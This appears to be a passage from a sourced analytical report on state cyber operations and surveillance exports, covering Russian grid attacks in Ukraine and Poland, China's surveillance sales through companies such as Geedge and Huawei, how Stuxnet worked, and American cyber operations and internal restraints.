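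The evidence for the FSB is stronger, because hackers can imitate or share a program more easily than they can borrow another service's network of hijacked devices. Both findings could be partly right if one service used the other's tools, though nobody has shown this. Both suspected services belong to the Russian state.

Who carried out the attack also matters for judging China's access to American utilities. Dragonfly had spent more than a decade entering energy companies' networks in Europe and the United States. Governments had warned about it repeatedly, as they now warn about China's Volt Typhoon, but CERT Polska knew of no earlier destructive attack by the group. If CERT Polska is right that Dragonfly was responsible, a group known for quiet access can start destroying equipment with little warning, even in a country its government is not at war with.

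### Malware and missiles

Russian missiles and drones have done far more damage to Ukraine's electricity supply than Russian hackers have. The 2015 hack deprived customers of up to 73 megawatt-hours, or 0.015% of what Ukraine used in a day, according to the encyclopedia article *2015 Ukraine power grid hack*. Between March and May 2024, missiles and drones knocked out about nine gigawatts of generating capacity, which was roughly half of the previous winter's peak demand and enough to produce 73 megawatt-hours in about half a minute.

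Missile strikes also do longer-lasting damage than cyberattacks. Engineers can close an open breaker within hours, but replacing a large transformer can take a year or more. Hackers may need months to prepare one evening's blackout, while an army can fire missiles at the same substation again the following week.

Some scholars doubted before the 2022 invasion that cyberattacks would do much to decide a war. Nadiya Kostyuk and Yuri Zhukov compared the timing of cyberattacks and fighting in Ukraine between 2014 and 2016 and found that the cyberattacks had no measurable effect on the battlefield. Lennart Maschmeyer argued in 2021 that hackers face a trade-off between speed, intensity and control. Faster operations tend to do less damage, and more damaging ones tend to escape the hackers' control. The 2015 blackout took months to prepare and lasted only hours, while NotPetya did enormous damage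 but spread to companies the attackers had no obvious reason to hit.

The argument fits the record in Ukraine well, but it may understate what hackers could do elsewhere. Ukraine had years of practice at repelling Russian attacks and extensive help from Western governments and companies, and its engineers could still run substations by hand. A more automated grid with fewer trained crews might take longer to recover. Three failed attempts, against the relays in 2016, the substations in April 2022 and the large Polish plant in 2025, could also have done much more damage than any that succeeded. The Kyivstar hack cut off phone service on a far larger scale than missiles had.

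Cyberattacks can also let a government harm a country without going to war with it. When hackers stopped a turbine at a Polish heating plant, Poland's allies responded with statements and sanctions. If Russia had fired a missile at the plant, NATO would have had to consider a military response.

### What it cost Russia

Sanctions and criminal charges mostly came years after the attacks, and most of them targeted individuals. The US Treasury cited NotPetya when it imposed sanctions on the GRU in March 2018. In July 2020 the EU's first cyber sanctions included Unit 74455, for NotPetya and the attacks on Ukraine's grid. That October American prosecutors charged six of the unit's officers over the 2015 and 2016 blackouts, NotPetya and an attack on the 2018 Winter Olympics. They estimated that three NotPetya victims alone lost nearly $1 billion. In 2022 they unsealed charges against three FSB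 officers over Dragonfly's intrusions into energy companies. None of the nine officers has stood trial, and Russia does not extradite its citizens.

Companies had no practical way to make Russia pay for the damage. Merck turned to its insurers, but some refused to cover its NotPetya losses because their policies excluded acts of war. Courts in New Jersey sided with Merck, and the last insurers settled in 2024.

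In July 2025 Britain sanctioned more GRU officers, accusing one unit of reconnaissance on a theatre in Mariupol before Russian air strikes there in 2022. Local officials put the death toll at about 300, and Russia has denied deliberately targeting the theatre, according to Arab News' *UK sanctions senior Russian GRU officers over cyberattacks*. The EU and NATO condemned Russian sabotage and cyberattacks the same day, according to Agence Europe's *EU and NATO denounce Russia's hybrid activities*. The attack on Poland came five months later, but hackers had probably been inside the large heating plant since the spring.

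The attack on Poland's grid drew the broadest response so far. The UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* names 24 people and organisations, including three senior GRU figures, a company accused of recruiting hackers from Russian universities, and people behind the pro-Kremlin media outlet Rybar. The EU added nine people and four entities, according to its diplomatic service's *Statement by the High Representative on behalf of the European Union*. The service's *Exposing Russia's malicious cyber ecosystem* (2026) calls this the EU's largest package of cyber sanctions to date. France said it would summon the Russian ambassador, according to The Record's *Russia's FSB blamed for Poland grid attack*. On the same day, the United States and a dozen allies warned that Centre 16 was searching the internet for devices with weak or default passwords. Such passwords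 had helped the hackers damage the Polish sites.

Peskov rejected the accusations the next day. According to *Peskov* (2026), a report in the Russian government's newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, he said that Russia had for years been blamed, always without proof, for things it had not done. In June, Vladimir Putin had mocked European accusations as resting on the phrase "highly likely" and said that nobody had proved a single one. Governments do often withhold their evidence, but this objection is weaker for the Polish attack, because CERT Polska published a detailed account of the intrusion and its reasons for linking it to Static Tundra. Russia has not offered a competing explanation of the same technical findings. But it has long proposed a UN treaty on information security and presents itself as the side that wants rules.

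Peskov said that Russia had adapted to tens of thousands of sanctions and would keep finding ways around them. He had reason to play them down, but a few dozen more names would probably change little. Britain alone had already sanctioned over 3,400 targets connected with the war in Ukraine. Most of those added in July were hackers, officers and propagandists, who may have little money or property in Europe to lose.

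Russia has shown one sign of greater caution since NotPetya. No later attack that Western governments attribute to it has spread around the world. The 2022 version of Industroyer targeted one company's equipment, and the wiper used in Poland could not spread by itself. The GRU may have learned from the sanctions and indictments, or from the infection of Russian companies. It may also simply have found precise attacks more useful once the invasion began. But its attacks on Ukraine's electricity, heating and telephones continued through every round of penalties, and by the end of 2025 hackers working for Russia were destroying equipment in NATO countries.

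## China's exports of surveillance systems

Chinese companies have installed surveillance equipment in dozens of countries at the request of the governments there. Those governments mostly use it to watch their own citizens. The seller earns money and influence, and in some cases keeps access to the equipment.

The trade is about 20 years old. By the mid-2000s China had reportedly supplied Zimbabwe's government with radio jammers, according to Radio Free Asia's *China's homegrown tech boosts global surveillance, social controls* (2025). Since then, China's exports have grown into complete surveillance systems.

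### What a buyer gets

The best-known product is the "safe city", in which police link street cameras to software that compares faces and number plates with lists of wanted people. Officers watch the footage in a command centre and send out patrols. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, names Huawei, Hikvision, ZTE and CloudWalk among the Chinese companies behind such projects in Asia, Africa and the Middle East.

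Ecuador bought one of the earliest national systems. The New York Times reported in 2019 that Huawei and the Chinese state-owned company CEIEC built it from 2011, with about 4,300 cameras, and that Chinese loans helped pay for it. The police used the footage, and so did the domestic intelligence agency, which had a record of harassing the president's opponents.

Other products work inside telephone and internet networks. Filtering equipment examines traffic as it passes and blocks chosen websites and apps. Interception equipment lets an official enter a person's phone number and receive their calls, texts and location.

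Chinese sellers often offer a whole surveillance system as one low-priced package, according to the Perth USAsia Centre's *Surveillance for sale*. Steven Feldstein's 2019 index of AI surveillance for the Carnegie Endowment found that soft loans often accompanied the sales pitch, notably in Kenya, Laos, Mongolia, Uganda and Uzbekistan. But the loans may not decide many sales. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) found no sign that countries receiving more Chinese aid were more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI.

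Chinese companies and the Chinese state both provide training. In 2018 Freedom House, an American group that monitors civil liberties, found that representatives of 36 of the 65 countries it studied had attended Chinese seminars on new media or managing information.

### How many countries have bought

Feldstein's index lists AI surveillance in at least 75 of 176 countries. Chinese companies supplied it in 63, Huawei alone in at least 50, and American companies in 32. The index covers safe cities, face recognition and "smart policing", which means using data to direct police work. It includes any country that had the technology, whether or not the country had abused it. Liberal democracies were more likely to have such systems than closed autocracies.

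Estimates of China's surveillance exports vary with what researchers count. In 2019 the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington found 73 Huawei safe city agreements in 52 countries. Sheena Greitens, a political scientist, counted at least 80 countries that had adopted Chinese surveillance or public security platforms between 2008 and 2019.

Beraja and colleagues built a larger dataset from Feldstein's sources and from the websites and press coverage of surveillance AI companies. They found 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, from 36 exporting countries to 136 importing ones. China was the exporter in 250 deals and the United States in 215. China sold to 83 of the world's 100 largest economies, and the United States sold to 57.

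These figures include sales to private buyers, on the grounds that many such buyers work for governments. They also depend on companies announcing what they sell. The price is known for only about 5% of the deals, so a small contract counts as much as a national camera network.

The data stop in 2021, but China was still the largest exporter of AI-powered surveillance in December 2025, according to a summary of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's report *The Party's AI* in Schneier on Security's *Chinese Surveillance and AI* (2025).

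### Uganda and Zambia

In August 2019 the Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei employees had personally helped officials in Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents. Its main sources were security officials in the two countries.

In Uganda, a police cyber unit wanted to read the messages of Bobi Wine, a pop star who had become an opposition member of parliament. When the spyware it already had failed, officers asked Huawei's engineers, who got in within days. The authorities then stopped Wine's planned rallies and arrested him and dozens of his supporters. In Zambia, according to the newspaper, Huawei staff helped the government get into the phones and Facebook pages of bloggers who ran an opposition news site, and the police tracked the bloggers down.

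Huawei rejected the report as unfounded and inaccurate and said its code of conduct forbids staff to compromise customers' data. Zambia's government also denied it, although a spokesman for the ruling party had told the newspaper that Huawei helped find people who spread what he called fake news.

The Journal found no evidence that Beijing had ordered the help, that Huawei's executives in China knew of it, or that anything particular to Huawei's equipment made the spying possible. If the account is right, the engineers were skilled helpers who were already on site. Their presence mattered because the Ugandan unit had tried and failed on its own.

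### Geedge Networks

The evidence is much better for Geedge Networks, a Chinese company founded in 2018. Its co-founder and chief scientist, Fang Binxing, is known as the father of the Great Firewall, China's internet censorship system. More than 100,000 of the company's internal documents leaked in 2024, and journalists and rights groups spent about a year reading them before publishing their findings in September 2025. Activists then put the whole collection online so that others could check it. Computer scientists have since built a working copy of the company's main product from the leaked source code.

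That product, the Tiangou Secure Gateway, goes into the data centres of a country's telecommunications companies. The leaked diagrams of a data centre in Yangon, Myanmar's largest city, show a device that taps the optical fibre and sends a copy of all passing traffic to Geedge's machines. These machines identify the site or app each connection belongs to, apply the government's rules and keep a record. A second program, Cyber Narrator, lets officials search the records, for example to find people who use virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide what a user is doing online.

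Encryption limits what officials can see. Geedge advertises that its system can decrypt some web traffic by interfering with the certificates that prove a site is genuine. When the system cannot decrypt traffic, it records only metadata, but this can still reveal who uses a banned app and roughly where their phone is.

Kazakhstan was the first foreign government to buy from Geedge, according to Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025). Ethiopia followed in about 2021, after war broke out in its Tigray region, and Pakistan in 2023. The files also mention a fifth national customer, which journalists could identify only by its label, A24.

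Myanmar's military government, which took power in a coup in February 2021, tested a surveillance system from the Chinese company Geedge between June and November 2022. Justice For Myanmar's *Silk Road of Surveillance* (2025) reports that 13 telecommunications companies had installed it in 26 data centres by 2024. Geedge gave the government a list of 55 apps to block first, including the encrypted messaging app Signal.

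One of the companies, the internet provider Frontiir, denied having Geedge's equipment, though the files include a diagram of it in Frontiir's data centre. State-backed funds from Britain, Norway and Denmark had invested in Frontiir. The British and Danish funds told Justice For Myanmar that they would consider its findings.

Geedge continued to support its customers after installation. The Myanmar package included three years of free support, with monthly updates and visits by technicians. After that, the ministry was expected to pay for further support, including two Geedge engineers stationed in the country. *Internet Censorship Tools Exported Along Belt and Road* (Tong and Cai, 2025) reports that local officials choose what to block through a simple interface, while the company controls the underlying software and updates it from China. Geedge also pools the addresses of VPN servers it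 finds in any customer's country, so a server detected in Ethiopia may soon stop working for users in Pakistan.

Researchers at InterSecLab, who worked on the leak, found that Geedge employees in China managed the systems remotely. They also found that customers' user data reached students at MESA Lab, a research group in the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. *Geedge Cases* (Sheffey, Zohaib and colleagues, 2026) supports this with large lists of website names found in the lab's files. The lists are labelled with Geedge's code for Ethiopia and seem to come from taps on a network.

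The arrangement may differ between countries. The diagrams for Myanmar suggest that the network for managing the equipment had its own cables and no internet connection. If so, Geedge's staff would have had to be on site, or have someone's help, to reach it.

The documents show more about the system's capabilities than about how governments have used it. Tong and Cai found no direct evidence that Myanmar's government had used it to target activists. Justice For Myanmar cites nearly 1,500 arrests there between 2022 and 2024 for posts on Facebook, TikTok and Telegram, but officials can read public posts without a firewall.

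Censorship is easier to test from outside. Sheffey and colleagues took 6.9 million website names from the leak and tried to reach them from several countries. They found 113,796 blocked in Pakistan and 3,131 in Myanmar. The tests do not show that Geedge's equipment did the blocking, since a country can have several filters.

The leak contains no order from the Chinese government to sell abroad. Fang said he founded Geedge in response to Beijing's policy of encouraging companies to "go global", and the company works closely with the state laboratory. It was small, with revenue of $18.5 million in 2021, according to Justice For Myanmar's *The Myanmar junta's partners in digital surveillance and censorship*. Beijing may have needed only to allow a business that served its interests.

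### The African Union headquarters

A Chinese company allegedly helped Ugandan and Zambian officials watch other people. The African Union (AU), which represents the continent's governments, was a customer that was allegedly watched.

China paid about $200 million for the African Union (AU) headquarters in Addis Ababa, which opened in January 2012, and Huawei supplied much of the computer equipment. In January 2018 the French newspaper Le Monde, citing unnamed people inside the organisation, reported that technicians had noticed a year earlier that data traffic peaked every night between midnight and two in the morning, when the offices were almost empty. The newspaper said the building's servers were copying their contents to servers in Shanghai, and had apparently done so for five years. The AU bought its own servers and turned down a Chinese offer to configure them. A later search found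 microphones in desks and walls.

China's ambassador to the AU called the report absurd. Moussa Faki Mahamat, who led the AU's administration, also dismissed it after a visit to Beijing. Huawei said that if data had leaked, its equipment was not the source. Nobody has made the traffic logs or the microphones public. But the Financial Times confirmed the main points with its own sources, and the AU did replace its servers. AU leaders' denials carry limited weight, because China had given the AU the building and was a major lender to many of its member governments.

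In 2020, Reuters reported on an internal African Union memo about another breach. Japanese researchers had warned the organisation that a hacking group they linked to China was copying footage from security cameras at its headquarters. This time the hackers hid the transfers among ordinary network traffic during working hours. Beijing routinely denies such hacking.

The AU kept working with Huawei and signed a new cooperation agreement with it in 2019. It had few wealthier partners who could help it, and some were no safer. The same Le Monde article reported that Britain's GCHQ had intercepted AU officials' calls and emails.

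### Do the exports spread repression?

Critics argue that China is spreading its own form of government. Its companies developed these tools to control people at home, and Geedge tested features in Xinjiang, where the state closely watches the Uyghur minority. One Geedge feature maps a person's relationships from their contacts and online groups. Another raises an alert when someone on a list changes a SIM card or calls abroad. A government that buys the system may gain abilities it could not have developed itself. According to The Globe and Mail's *Leaked files show a Chinese company is exporting the Great Firewall's censorship* (2025), Geedge offered the governments of Kazakhstan, Ethiopia and Myanmar technology they had not had before.

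The opposing view is that repressive governments want such tools anyway and will buy them from whoever sells them. For example, Pakistan's first national web filter, installed in 2018, came from the Canadian company Sandvine, which left in 2023 amid criticism. Geedge took over the same year and apparently reused some of Sandvine's equipment.

Beraja and colleagues tested several parts of this dispute. They compared sales of surveillance AI with sales of other advanced technology, such as robots, to account for countries that buy a lot from China in general. They classed countries scoring below 7 on Polity, a common scale of democracy, as weak democracies or autocracies.

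China's sales of surveillance AI were more skewed towards autocracies and weak democracies than its sales of other technology, by about 22 percentage points, though this estimate is fairly imprecise (standard error 10 points). American sales showed no such skew. About half of China's deals were still with mature democracies, so most of the difference is in which technologies each group of countries buys from which supplier.

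The timing of the sales also suggests that buyers' demand drives the trade. Weak democracies and autocracies were more likely to buy surveillance AI from China in years with more protests and other unrest than usual. There was no such rise in the years before the unrest, in mature democracies, or in purchases of American systems. Purchases of Chinese weapons also rose in years of unrest.

Elections in countries that bought Chinese surveillance AI during unrest also became less fair and free. The authors do not claim that the technology caused this. They think the purchases and the decline were probably both part of a government's effort to tighten control. Countries that bought American surveillance AI during unrest showed a similar decline, though the estimate is less certain, which supports that reading. The authors also found that 1 of 21 countries that bought more than the median during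 unrest later became a consolidated democracy, compared with 5 of 23 that bought less. With so few cases, a handful of unusual countries could explain the gap.

The political scientists Erin Baggott Carter and Brett Carter found that Huawei projects in Africa were followed by more digital repression in autocracies but not in democracies, where courts and legislatures could restrain the government.

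China's surveillance exports seem to make repression easier for governments that already want it, but there is little evidence that they turn democracies into autocracies. Their effect probably depends on whether buyers could get similar systems elsewhere. Pakistan had other suppliers, but Myanmar had fewer after Western governments restricted sales to it, so China's willingness to sell probably made more difference in Myanmar.

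### Suppliers elsewhere

Western companies supply repressive governments too. According to Amnesty International's *Pakistan* (2025), the German company Utimaco and the Emirati company Datafusion supplied Pakistan's interception system, which can cover more than four million people at a time. The country's armed forces and main spy agency can use it to access calls, texts and locations. Geedge's filter in Pakistan relied on parts from the American company Niagara Networks and software from the French company Thales. Thales said its software only managed licences and had nothing to do with surveillance. In 2020, before Myanmar's coup, its state telephone company worked with the Israeli company Cognyte on equipment for tapping calls.

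NSO Group, another Israeli company, is the closest comparison for a supplier that stays involved after the sale. Its spyware, Pegasus, can take over a phone without the owner clicking on anything, and the customer can then read messages and switch on the microphone. In 2021 NSO said it had 60 customers in 40 countries, all of them government agencies, and that it sold only for use against crime and terrorism. But researchers found Pegasus on the phones of journalists, lawyers and opposition politicians. In a lawsuit against NSO, WhatsApp argued that customers did little more than enter a phone number and NSO's systems did the rest.

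Israel's defence ministry has to license each sale of Pegasus, which gives the government something to offer other countries. The New York Times reported in 2022 that Mexico and Panama had moved closer to Israel in United Nations votes after gaining access to it. The shift could have had other causes, but the newspaper also reported that Israel renewed Saudi Arabia's access in 2020 after the crown prince called the Israeli prime minister.

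China is not the only country to use surveillance sales as a tool of foreign policy, or to sell to governments that abuse the technology. Its companies differ mainly in range, because they can supply the cameras, the telephone network and the censorship system together. They also face less pressure to stop. The United States put Sandvine on a trade blacklist in February 2024, after the company had left Pakistan, and removed it in October, after it had left dozens of countries and promised to concentrate on democracies. The difference is one of degree, since only IBM, Microsoft and Google had announced limits on sales among the 23 American companies that Beraja and colleagues studied.

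### Selling a capability instead of keeping it

The NSA kept ETERNALBLUE to itself because the tool would stop working once Microsoft learned of the flaw. A camera network or a web filter keeps working after everyone knows about it, so its maker can sell it to many governments. A government that buys one gains power over its own people, who cannot match or easily detect the surveillance, but China does not give up an advantage over that government.

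The sales also give China influence, because customers need spare parts, updates and engineers, and their officials learn to run their internet in a Chinese way. At an event in January 2024, Fang spoke of promoting "Chinese solutions to the world". A supplier that can log in to a foreign country's network may also be able to collect data from it, as the Ethiopian files suggest. Such access is less secret than the rigging of Crypto AG's machines, but the AU may not have known what its servers were doing.

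There is little evidence so far that China has used customers' dependence on its surveillance systems to coerce them. Such a threat would also be weaker because customers can look for another supplier. Pakistan replaced its Canadian filter within about a year, though a government threatened by Geedge would have to find a replacement while its censorship was failing.

The people under surveillance have fewer options. When Amnesty International asked 20 companies about their part in Pakistan's surveillance systems, only two answered its questions about the findings. The German and Canadian export control offices acknowledged its letters but did not answer its questions, and Pakistan's government did not reply.

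## American sabotage operations and cases where states held back

Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme, could do damage in only one factory. The New York Times reported in 2012 that the United States and Israel had developed it together, that George W. Bush had approved the operation and that Barack Obama had expanded it. Because the code became public, researchers could work out what its makers wanted to destroy and what they took care to leave alone.

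### How Stuxnet worked

The factory was the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Its centrifuges spin uranium gas very fast to separate the lighter atoms that reactors and bombs need. Small Siemens industrial computers control the centrifuges, and Iran kept these computers off the internet.

Stuxnet crossed the air gap at Natanz on USB sticks and inside the project files engineers use to program Siemens controllers. A zero-day flaw in Windows let the malware run as soon as somebody opened a folder on an infected stick. Symantec researchers Falliere, O Murchu and Chien (2011) found in *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* that each copy logged the computers it had passed through, and the logs led back to five organisations in Iran. The attackers probably chose these organisations because their staff or files would eventually reach Natanz. Yahoo News reported in 2019 that an Iranian engineer working for Dutch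 intelligence had also helped to get the malware into the plant.

Stuxnet searched each computer for a controller connected to at least 33 frequency converters, the devices that set a motor's speed, from either of two manufacturers, one Finnish and one Iranian. The motors also had to be running at between 807 and 1,210 hertz, and few machines outside uranium enrichment turn that fast. Stuxnet left the controller alone unless all these conditions were met.

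If everything matched, Stuxnet monitored the system for about two weeks. Then it raised the speed from 1,064 hertz to 1,410 for 15 minutes, close to the point where the rotor breaks. About four weeks later it slowed the motors to 2 hertz for 50 minutes, and after another four weeks it repeated the cycle. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* concluded from these figures that the target was the IR-1, Iran's standard centrifuge. During an attack, Stuxnet suspended the plant's own control program. The operators' screens took their readings from that program, so they kept showing the last normal speed, according to *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) by the German control systems expert Ralph Langner.

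According to Symantec's *Stuxnet 0.5*, an older version instead closed the valves that feed gas into the centrifuges, so that flow stopped and pressure could build up. Meanwhile, it replayed previously recorded normal readings to the operators. This version was in circulation by November 2007 and spread only through infected project files, which made it hard to find but slow to reach new machines. The later version used more zero-days and spread much more aggressively, and investigators found it comparatively quickly, as Schneier notes in *More on Stuxnet* (2013). This change also fits Maschmeyer's trade-off between speed, intensity and control.

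### Damage, limits and escape

The institute estimated that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. Natanz then had about 8,700, and Iran normally replaced up to 10% a year because of defects, according to Zetter (2011). Stuxnet therefore seems to have caused at least a normal year's losses in a few months. Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, then Iran's president, admitted that a software attack had affected the centrifuges.

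American officials, who had reason to view Stuxnet favorably, told the New York Times that it had set Iran back by 18 months to two years. Iran's output of enriched uranium kept rising, and the institute found the overall effect hard to assess, though Stuxnet failed if its aim was to destroy the whole plant.

Stuxnet's makers could probably have broken many more centrifuges at once. Langner argues that they chose to wear the machines out slowly so that Iran's engineers would blame their own equipment. This restraint mainly protected the operation, but other limits protected outsiders. Besides checking for its target, Stuxnet could spread from each infected USB stick to only three computers, and it stopped spreading altogether on 24 June 2012. Richard Clarke, a former White House counterterrorism official, told Smithsonian magazine that the code looked as if lawyers had gone over it.

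These limits did not keep Stuxnet inside Iran. In June 2010 a small Belarusian security company found it on the computers of an Iranian customer, and by September it had infected about 100,000 machines, roughly 60% of them in Iran. Sources told The New York Times that a programming error had let it out of Natanz on an engineer's laptop. Logs examined by Symantec suggest a simpler explanation, that it spread from the five organisations where the attackers had released it. Nobody has reported physical damage outside Natanz, but thousands of owners had to clean their computers, and anyone could now study the method. According to the newspaper, Obama asked whether to stop the operation and decided to continue.

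### Implants in Iran and Russia

While Stuxnet was still at work, the Pentagon prepared a much larger cyberattack plan called Nitro Zeus. *US had cyberattack plan if Iran nuclear dispute led to conflict* (Mazetti and Sanger, 2016) describes it as a plan to disable Iran's air defences, communications and important parts of its power grid if diplomacy failed and a war began. At its height, the planning involved thousands of people and cost tens of millions of dollars, and the Americans placed implants in Iranian networks to prepare for it, according to Sanger and Mazzetti in *U.S. Had Cyberattack Plan If Iran Nuclear Dispute Led to Conflict*. The Conversation's *Cyberwar is here to stay* reports that the plan also included the option of using a worm against a second enrichment site, Fordow. Washington shelved the plan after the 2015 nuclear deal.

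In Nitro Zeus, the United States prepositioned itself in Iranian networks on a national scale, as it would later accuse Volt Typhoon of doing in American utilities. The accounts of the operation come from American officials who spoke to journalists and film-makers, and nobody has published the plan itself.

The Washington Post reported in 2017 that Obama, in his last weeks in office, had approved planting cyberweapons in Russian infrastructure. In June 2019 the New York Times reported that the United States had stepped up its intrusions into Russia's electricity grid and was leaving malware there, partly as a warning. Donald Trump called the story untrue and "a virtual act of treason". The Times said national security officials had raised no concerns about publishing it, which suggests that the government did not want the operation kept entirely secret. No Russian utility or outside researcher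 has published evidence of the implants, so they are much less well documented than China's footholds in America.

### Venezuela and Iran in 2026

On 3 January 2026 American special forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas. Trump said the city's lights had gone out "due to a certain expertise that we have". According to Latin Times, the New York Times, citing US officials, reported that a cyberattack had cut the power and that planners had timed it for the early hours to limit the risk to civilians.

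Physical damage, rather than a cyberattack, may have caused the blackout. CyberScoop's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* (2026) reports that videos from Caracas show bullet holes, fires and wrecked equipment at three or more substations, and that engineers who saw them said this damage alone could explain the outages. A Venezuelan digital rights advocate told the site that few areas lost power, and only for a couple of hours, which fits broken equipment better than a hack. The Pentagon and US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, had not confirmed that a cyberattack caused the blackout. *Layered Ambiguity*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, adds that Venezuela's grid was already in poor repair.

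Officials have spoken more openly about the rest. General Joshua Rudd (2026), who leads both Cyber Command and the NSA, told the Senate in *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd* that Cyber Command had contributed "cyber effects and intelligence" to the raid. Matishak (2026) reported in *CIA official touts agency's Cyber Mission Center in capture of Venezuela's Maduro* that in September the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, credited his agency's hackers with the intelligence that located Maduro. Both men were praising their own organisations, but the spying is still better established than the blackout.

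The war with Iran began on 28 February. Two days later General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that Cyber Command and Space Command had been the "first movers", disrupting Iran's communications and sensors before more than 100 aircraft attacked (Iran Watch transcript, *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*, 2026). He did not distinguish Cyber Command's part in the disruption from Space Command's.

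Iran's internet traffic fell to about 4% of normal, but CSIS's *How Will Cyber Warfare Shape the U.S.-Israel Conflict with Iran?* attributes most of the drop to the Iranian government's own shutdown of the network. Lawfare reports that the shutdown began about four hours into the attack, and suggests that such shutdowns may limit how useful hacking can be in wartime.

Attacks like those Caine described depend on access that can take months or years to gain, according to Breaking Defense (2026). If Caine's account is right, the Americans must have been inside some Iranian systems well before the first missile was launched. Rudd also told senators that his command had carried out more than 8,000 missions in 2025, a quarter more than the year before (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive Testimony on the Posture of United States Special Operations Command*, 2026). He did not say how many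 were attacks, and many were probably defensive.

### Attacks that Washington dropped

Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American planners proposed to hack the country's financial system and freeze billions of dollars in Saddam Hussein's accounts so that he could not pay his troops or buy supplies. The New York Times reported in 2009 that the planners were confident it would work but never got approval. Officials in the Bush administration feared that the damage would spread through connected banks to the rest of the Middle East, Europe and perhaps the United States.

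In the first hours of the war, the Americans attacked Iraq's communications with bombs, jamming and hacking, which also interrupted phone service in neighbouring countries that shared the same systems. The administration thought this disruption acceptable, so its objection in the banking case was to damage that could spread to the world economy, including the American economy.

In March 2011 the Obama administration considered opening its air campaign in Libya by breaking into the network that linked Muammar Gaddafi's radars to his missile batteries. The New York Times reported that October that officials rejected the idea because it might set a precedent that Russia or China could cite, because lawyers could not agree on whether the president needed to inform Congress, and because hackers had little time to find a way into the network. One official compared such tools to a Ferrari that stays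 in the garage until the big race. The proposal was dropped before it reached the most senior people in the White House, and cruise missiles and aircraft destroyed the air defences instead.

The United States held back from cyberattacks on Iraq and Libya but bombed both countries, and in Libya it chose bombing over hacking. The explanations for this restraint come from anonymous officials looking back, and fear of setting a precedent is a more flattering reason than lack of access. The shortage of time in Libya may have mattered more than reported.

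### The 2015 pledge

China's case is the best test of whether outside pressure makes a state hold back, because the record includes a threat, a written promise, and a count of intrusions before and after.

By 2014 US officials had complained for years that Chinese hackers stole American companies' secrets and passed them to Chinese competitors. That May, prosecutors charged five PLA officers with stealing from firms including US Steel and Westinghouse. In April 2015 Obama signed an order allowing sanctions on people and companies that profited from such theft. At the end of August the Washington Post reported that his officials were drafting sanctions against Chinese companies, weeks before Xi Jinping's planned state visit to Washington. China quickly sent a senior security official, Meng Jianzhu, to negotiate.

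On 25 September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage. The promise did not cover ordinary espionage. China had recently been accused of taking the personnel records of more than 21 million people from the US government, and the agreement did not forbid similar thefts.

In June 2016 the American security company FireEye published a count of break-ins by 72 groups that it suspected of working from China. The number of networks they were active in fell from about 60 a month in early 2013 to fewer than 10 by May 2016. But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. FireEye thought the causes included Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces, public exposure of the hackers and the American indictments. Xi's campaign against corruption probably also made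 it riskier for officers to hack for private clients. FireEye could count only what its staff and products detected, so a switch to methods that were harder to detect would also look like a decline.

Some of the hacking became quieter as the work passed from the PLA to the Ministry of State Security and its contractors, who were harder to catch. In November 2018 Rob Joyce of the NSA said that China had gone well beyond the limits of the agreement. A month later the Justice Department charged two men with breaking into companies that run other firms' computer systems and using that access to reach the customers' data. It said the men had worked with the ministry. China denied the accusations. American trade officials also accused Beijing of getting technology through forced joint ventures and other means that the pledge never covered.

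The threat of sanctions very probably produced the pledge, since Meng's trip followed the sanctions leak so closely. The indictments may have contributed to the earlier decline, though their effect cannot be separated from that of Xi's reforms in the figures. By 2018 at the latest, China was again doing what it had promised to stop, and the sanctions Obama had threatened in 2015 were no longer an immediate prospect. American pressure seems to have reduced one kind of Chinese hacking for two or three years, at a time when the Chinese government had its own reasons to bring its hackers under control.

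### Two brakes inside the American government

The United States also restrains itself through internal rules. Under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which dates from 2010, agencies that find a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to the manufacturer, submit it to a board of officials. The board weighs the flaw's value for spying or attack against the danger to everyone who uses the software, and decides whether to tell the manufacturer. The process was largely dormant until 2014, when the White House revived it and said it would normally favour disclosure. The White House published the rules in November 2017, after the theft of EternalBlue had shown the harm that keeping a flaw secret could cause.

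The NSA said in 2015 that it had historically disclosed 91% of the flaws that went through its review, but it did not say how long it had used them first. The government later reported that agencies had disclosed 39 flaws in 2023 but gave no figure for those they kept. The review rules exempt flaws covered by agreements with a supplier or a foreign partner. In 2016 the FBI bought a way into a dead gunman's iPhone and said that it could not submit the flaw for review because it had not bought the technical details. No statute requires the review, so a president can change it.

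Britain's GCHQ described its own similar procedure in 2018. China, by contrast, has since 2021 required companies to report flaws to a government ministry within 48 hours, which may give Chinese intelligence an early look at them.

The other check on these operations was presidential approval. Presidential Policy Directive 20, which Obama signed in October 2012 and Snowden leaked the following year, required the president's consent for any cyber operation likely to have "significant consequences". These included deaths, serious damage to property, retaliation against the United States and serious harm to its foreign policy or economy. Other departments could object before an operation went ahead. The directive also told officials to draw up a list of possible foreign targets, so it did not rule out attacks in principle.

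Military commanders complained that the reviews took too long. In August 2018 Trump replaced the directive with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13, which lets him delegate many of these decisions to the defence secretary. Its text is still secret, and the White House kept it from Congress for more than a year. That summer Congress defined secret military hacking as a "traditional military activity". This exempted it from the stricter rules for covert action and removed much of the legal doubt that had troubled officials over Libya.

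Operations followed quickly. American newspapers reported that Cyber Command had cut off internet access at a Russian propaganda company on the day of the November 2018 elections, and that in June 2019 it had disabled a database that Iran's Revolutionary Guards used to plan attacks on oil tankers. The Biden administration reviewed the memorandum in 2022 but reportedly kept most of the delegated authority.

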